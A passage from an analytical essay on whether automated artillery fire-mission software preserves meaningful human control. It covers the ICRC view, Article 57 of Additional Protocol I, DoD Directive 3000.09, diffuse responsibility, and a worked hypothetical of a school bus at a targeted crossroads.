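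Artillery mostly does not share air defence's shortage of time. Devitt (2023) argues that judgments about human control must account for the tempo of the operation, and most artillery missions are slow enough for someone to call the observer or review the drone video. The self-defence argument is also weaker, since a target such as an enemy truck poses no immediate threat to the battery. That argument is strongest when enemy guns are already shelling the battery, and for missions against those guns the 4th Infantry Division removed almost every pause for human review.

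The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, the right altitude on their screens and another ship with the same data, but nobody used these to correct the mistake. An artillery staff with five minutes to spare can waste them in the same way. The staff also has to find the mistake before firing, because an ordinary shell can't be aborted in flight as a Patriot missile can.

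## Does judgment exercised in advance count as control?

In many of the artillery missions described above, people made their judgments before the target appeared, and the software applied them later. A defender of these systems can argue that people still exercised control, only earlier, while a critic can argue that they lost some control with every approval the software made unnecessary.

### The argument that control moved

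1. The software applies priorities and limits that people set.
2. Those people knew enough about the cases in which the software would apply them.
3. Someone can stop a mission that does not fit.

If all three hold, people control what the guns attack, even though they make most of their decisions hours before the shot.

The claim that people set the priorities is hard to dispute, since people wrote even TACFIRE's defaults.

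The argument is strongest where the earlier judgment is also the better one. A commander planning an attack can ask a lawyer, study the whole map and change his mind, while a lieutenant at three in the morning has little more than a grid reference and an impatient observer. Planning ahead can also leave room for a later check. In 2001 General Franks told Field Artillery that, for US patrols of southern Iraq, his command kept a list of targets and updated it every 24 hours. If a site with civilians around it threatened a pilot, he could not attack that site, but with his task force commander's approval he could attack another target on the list. All three premises look sound in this case, because the list was at most a day old, someone was looking at the ground, and a commander approved the switch.

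Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how militaries choose targets, broadens the argument in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) by looking for control across the whole targeting process. She objects to debates that picture one operator and one weapon. In an air strike planned in advance, analysts find the target, lawyers review it, specialists choose the bomb and a commander approves the attack. The pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates without seeing what is there, so many ordinary strikes would lack control if it had to lie with the pilot.

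Her description fits artillery well, since a gun crew has never known much about its targets. But it shows only where control might lie, not that there is enough of it. Some automated fire missions also differ from her air strike, in which analysts and lawyers examined a particular building. A staff that puts mortars on AFATDS's high-payoff list has examined only a type of target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, bases much of its case against autonomous weapons on the difference between choosing a target and activating a weapon that will choose one. Al Bayan's *Who Decides to Fire?* (2026) sets out the ICRC's reasoning. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may know the type of target but not whom the weapon will hit or when, because the weapon selects and attacks the specific target itself. When software only helps with a task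 such as navigation, the operator still makes the decision as long as he chooses the target and orders the fire.

By the ICRC's test, people mostly keep the decision in a mission that starts with an observer's report, because somebody chose the particular howitzer. The 4th Infantry Division's radar procedure is harder to defend, because it did not require anyone to choose the gun. The ICRC was describing weapons, so applying its test to fire-mission software is an extension.

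A defender can rightly reply that commanders have always given general orders without knowing every case, which makes the second premise a matter of degree. A staff can think through the narrow set of cases covered by "Mortars in these fields until noon", but not all those covered by "Mortars anywhere during the operation". The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area and duration, and an effective way to switch them off. An artillery staff could apply similar limits to its settings, which would also help with guidance that goes out of date.

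Limits set in advance can't cover everything. The ICRC points out that a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains protection within seconds, and that recognising this may require someone to understand a gesture. Staff officers writing settings the night before can't know that he will surrender. The less they could foresee, the more the argument that advance judgment counts as control depends on someone being able to stop the mission.

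The ability to stop a mission is often weaker than it looks. AFATDS can bypass operators by design, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but the wrong information. An observer who is still watching and has a working link to the guns can also stop a mission by calling "check firing", and he probably knows more than anyone at headquarters. But a radar detection may have no observer.

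### The argument that control eroded

1. Every handoff gave a person a chance to question the target.
2. Automatic routing removes handoffs.
3. Nothing of equal worth replaces them.

If these hold, people have less control than before, no matter how carefully they write the settings. Automatic routing removes handoffs when units use it as designed, but American units often went back to voice radio.

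Not every handoff gave someone a chance to question the target, because that takes information beyond the message he is passing on. A company's fire support officer might know where his own patrols were. A clerk who retyped a grid reference could notice a missing digit, but he could not tell that the "enemy truck" was an ambulance. Many handoffs only relayed data, and some clearance checks consisted of looking for a sticker on a map.

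Several readers of the same report are not independent checks. If each reader catches half of all mistaken targets, three readers with independent judgment would let through one mistake in eight. They would let through half, the same as a single reader, if relying on the same report made them all miss the same mistakes.

Separate observers can agree on a mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy, in which case the later reports were weaker evidence than they seemed.

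Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine decide. His case shows that several human checks can fail together, but not how often they succeed, because people rarely write articles about targets that somebody questioned and spared.

The weaker premise that some handoffs passed through a person who knew something useful still holds, and it is enough to make careless automation dangerous. If a staff removes five approvals to save time, four may have been clerical, but the fifth may have come from the one officer who knew about a reconnaissance team.

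Shared target records are the main evidence against the claim that nothing of equal worth replaces the handoffs. One officer with Delta's record can probably check a target's identity better than five officers with a typed request. But unlike a paper request, the record doesn't necessarily hold up the mission until someone opens it. A headquarters could restore that delay by holding each mission until someone had viewed the latest image.

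Diplomats have disagreed over a similar safeguard. RTVI's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that on 4 September, the last day of talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from a draft UN text, including one that would have had a person check targets selected by AI before a strike. On 18 November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

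Three days later, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding, which the ICRC regretted. Even the deleted provision might not have covered AFATDS, which follows rules written by people and may not count as AI for this purpose.

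### Who plans or decides upon an attack?

The main treaty rule on precautions is Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Ukraine is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Queguiner's survey in the *International Review of the Red Cross* quotes the article and reviews each duty. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. A separate rule, which does not specify who must act, requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent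 that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

In a routed fire mission, at least four people or groups might be the ones who plan or decide:

- The observer normally only requests fire, but his call for immediate suppression is very close to a decision.
- The author of the guidance plans attacks on a type of target. If a radar detection then goes straight to the guns, no later person chooses that target. Either the commander who approved this arrangement decided upon the attack or nobody did, and it would be strange if a commander could escape the duty by automating the mission.
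- The operator decides if the mission stops at his screen and he has the authority to refuse it. If it passes without stopping, he has decided nothing, though he may still be able to cancel it.
- The firing unit carries out the order. Its officers may have a real choice about whether to fire, but its gun crews can verify almost nothing about the target.

States have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty goes. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation limiting the main duties to commanders at battalion level or above, which it withdrew in 2005. The ICRC took the opposite view in its 1987 commentary, noting that most delegations wanted the rule to cover junior commanders in close combat too. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends only to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. "Practical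 possibility" is fairly vague, and Gaudreau notes in a study of states' reservations that vague terms often make a reservation's legal effect hard to assess.

The most sensible reading is that several people have the duty at once, each for what they can feasibly check. The staff must ask whether the settings suit the ground, and the operator must examine what is on the screen. Better technology can therefore increase the duty. An officer in 1990 could not look at a target twenty kilometres away, but one with live video can, and would need a reason not to.

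### The American standard

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US standard. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This position is close to the argument that control moved to earlier decisions.

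The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may help find them, rank them or time the shot. A program that chooses a gun for an observer's target is therefore at most part of a semi-autonomous system.

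The radar procedure comes closer to autonomy because no operator selected the individual gun, but the directive probably does not cover it. AFATDS is not a weapon, though one could treat it as part of a larger system that includes the howitzers. Even then, a crew fires the howitzers, and the directive exempts unguided munitions such as ordinary shells.

The distinction has practical effects. The directive requires designers to make autonomous weapons finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent and, if they can't, stop or ask an operator. A similar rule for AFATDS could make attack guidance expire unless someone renewed it.

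CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which suggests that the present definition does not clearly do so. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead. A broader definition would bring more software under review, but it could also cover so many maps and spreadsheets that reviewers would have little time for dangerous software.

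The 2023 text may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would protect people if a revision shortened testing or restricted human judgment over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September, but RTVI reports that no new version had appeared by the end of that month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Congress was considering its own rules and that a Senate panel had approved some by July.

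The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. If a unit adopted such systems, its officers would watch for attacks they should stop instead of starting attacks themselves. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger promise than the directive makes.

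### Responsibility spread over many people

Suppose an automatically routed mission kills a family. Everyone involved may have a true excuse: the observer only reported what he saw, the staff only set priorities, the mission never stopped at the operator's screen, and the battery fired at the coordinates it received.

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, goes further and argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told The Washington Post that weak rules on such weapons could mean more civilian deaths and less accountability, according to Glavcom's *AI Gets More Freedom* (2026). Thompson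 was discussing government offices, and Sparrow and Coyle autonomous weapons, so only part of what they say applies to a fire mission in which people still load the guns.

Responsibility does not have to shrink as more people share it. If two officers could each have stopped an attack and both carelessly let it through, each is fully to blame. Thompson also defended personal responsibility. Ramos immediately told his commander that the mistake was his own decision and responsibility, even though the intercepts, the snipers and the gunners had all supported the same conclusion.

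Ramos could say this because he had given the authorisation himself. A mission that runs without stopping for a person has no comparable authorisation, so the critics are right that automatic routing makes the problem worse. The Pentagon says, in a statement quoted by NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility rests "with the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. That could mean any of a great many people. An army could do better by naming, before the battle, the commander who answers for every mission that runs without review, and by recording who changed the software's settings. Ekelhof's view of control is compatible with this, but an army that spreads control over a process still has to say who is answerable for each part.

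### A bus at the crossroads

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is at a crossroads. Launchers are on the high-payoff list, no map restriction covers the crossroads, and a battery in range is available. The report goes in at 10:00, when the road is empty. At 10:02 a school bus arrives and cannot get past the launcher.

The battery needs three minutes to prepare, and its shells take 30 seconds to arrive. If three headquarters must first approve the mission in turn, they add three minutes.

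| Route | Who could know about the bus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals in turn, based on the original report | Nobody, if the observer has stopped watching | All three approve an attack on an empty road, and shells land at 10:06:30 |
| Straight to the guns, with the observer still watching | The observer | He has one minute to call "check firing" before the guns fire at 10:03 |
| Straight from a radar to the guns | Nobody | Shells land at 10:03:30 |
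| Assigned through a shared record with live video | Anyone watching the video | Someone must notice the bus and reach the battery within the same minute |

The argument that control moved is only partly right. The people who wrote the guidance were right about launchers and may have known that buses used the road, but they could not have known that one would be there at 10:02. They could have forbidden fire at the crossroads during school hours, but that ban would also have protected the launcher. People had control only if someone could see the bus and stop the guns, and nobody could do that in the radar case.

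The first route keeps every handoff and still hits the bus, which weakens the argument that control eroded. The approvals lengthen the time in which a bus can arrive. If buses reach the crossroads at random, once an hour on average, and always get stuck, the chance that one arrives between the report and the impact is about 10 percent with the approvals and 6 percent without them. If the observer keeps watching and can stop the guns until they fire, the risk is limited to the 30 seconds of flight and falls below 1 percent.

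The critic's case is stronger if an officer at the second headquarters has spoken to the village school and knows that its bus passes at about ten. His approval is then worth more than the other two combined, and automatic routing would remove it unless the staff had marked what he knew on the map or made missions near the school wait for his approval.

After the observer sees the bus, someone still has to decide whether to fire. Article 57 forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and destroying one launcher would rarely justify killing a busload of children. If the launcher is about to fire into a crowded town, the commander's choice may be much harder. The observer can stop the guns before asking the commander, which gives the commander time to decide.

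In the radar case, investigators would have to begin with the commander who allowed detections to go to the guns without anyone looking at the ground. The question under Article 57 is whether it was feasible to look. It was feasible if a drone was already over the crossroads, but it may not have been if enemy rockets were killing his soldiers and he had no drone or observer nearby.
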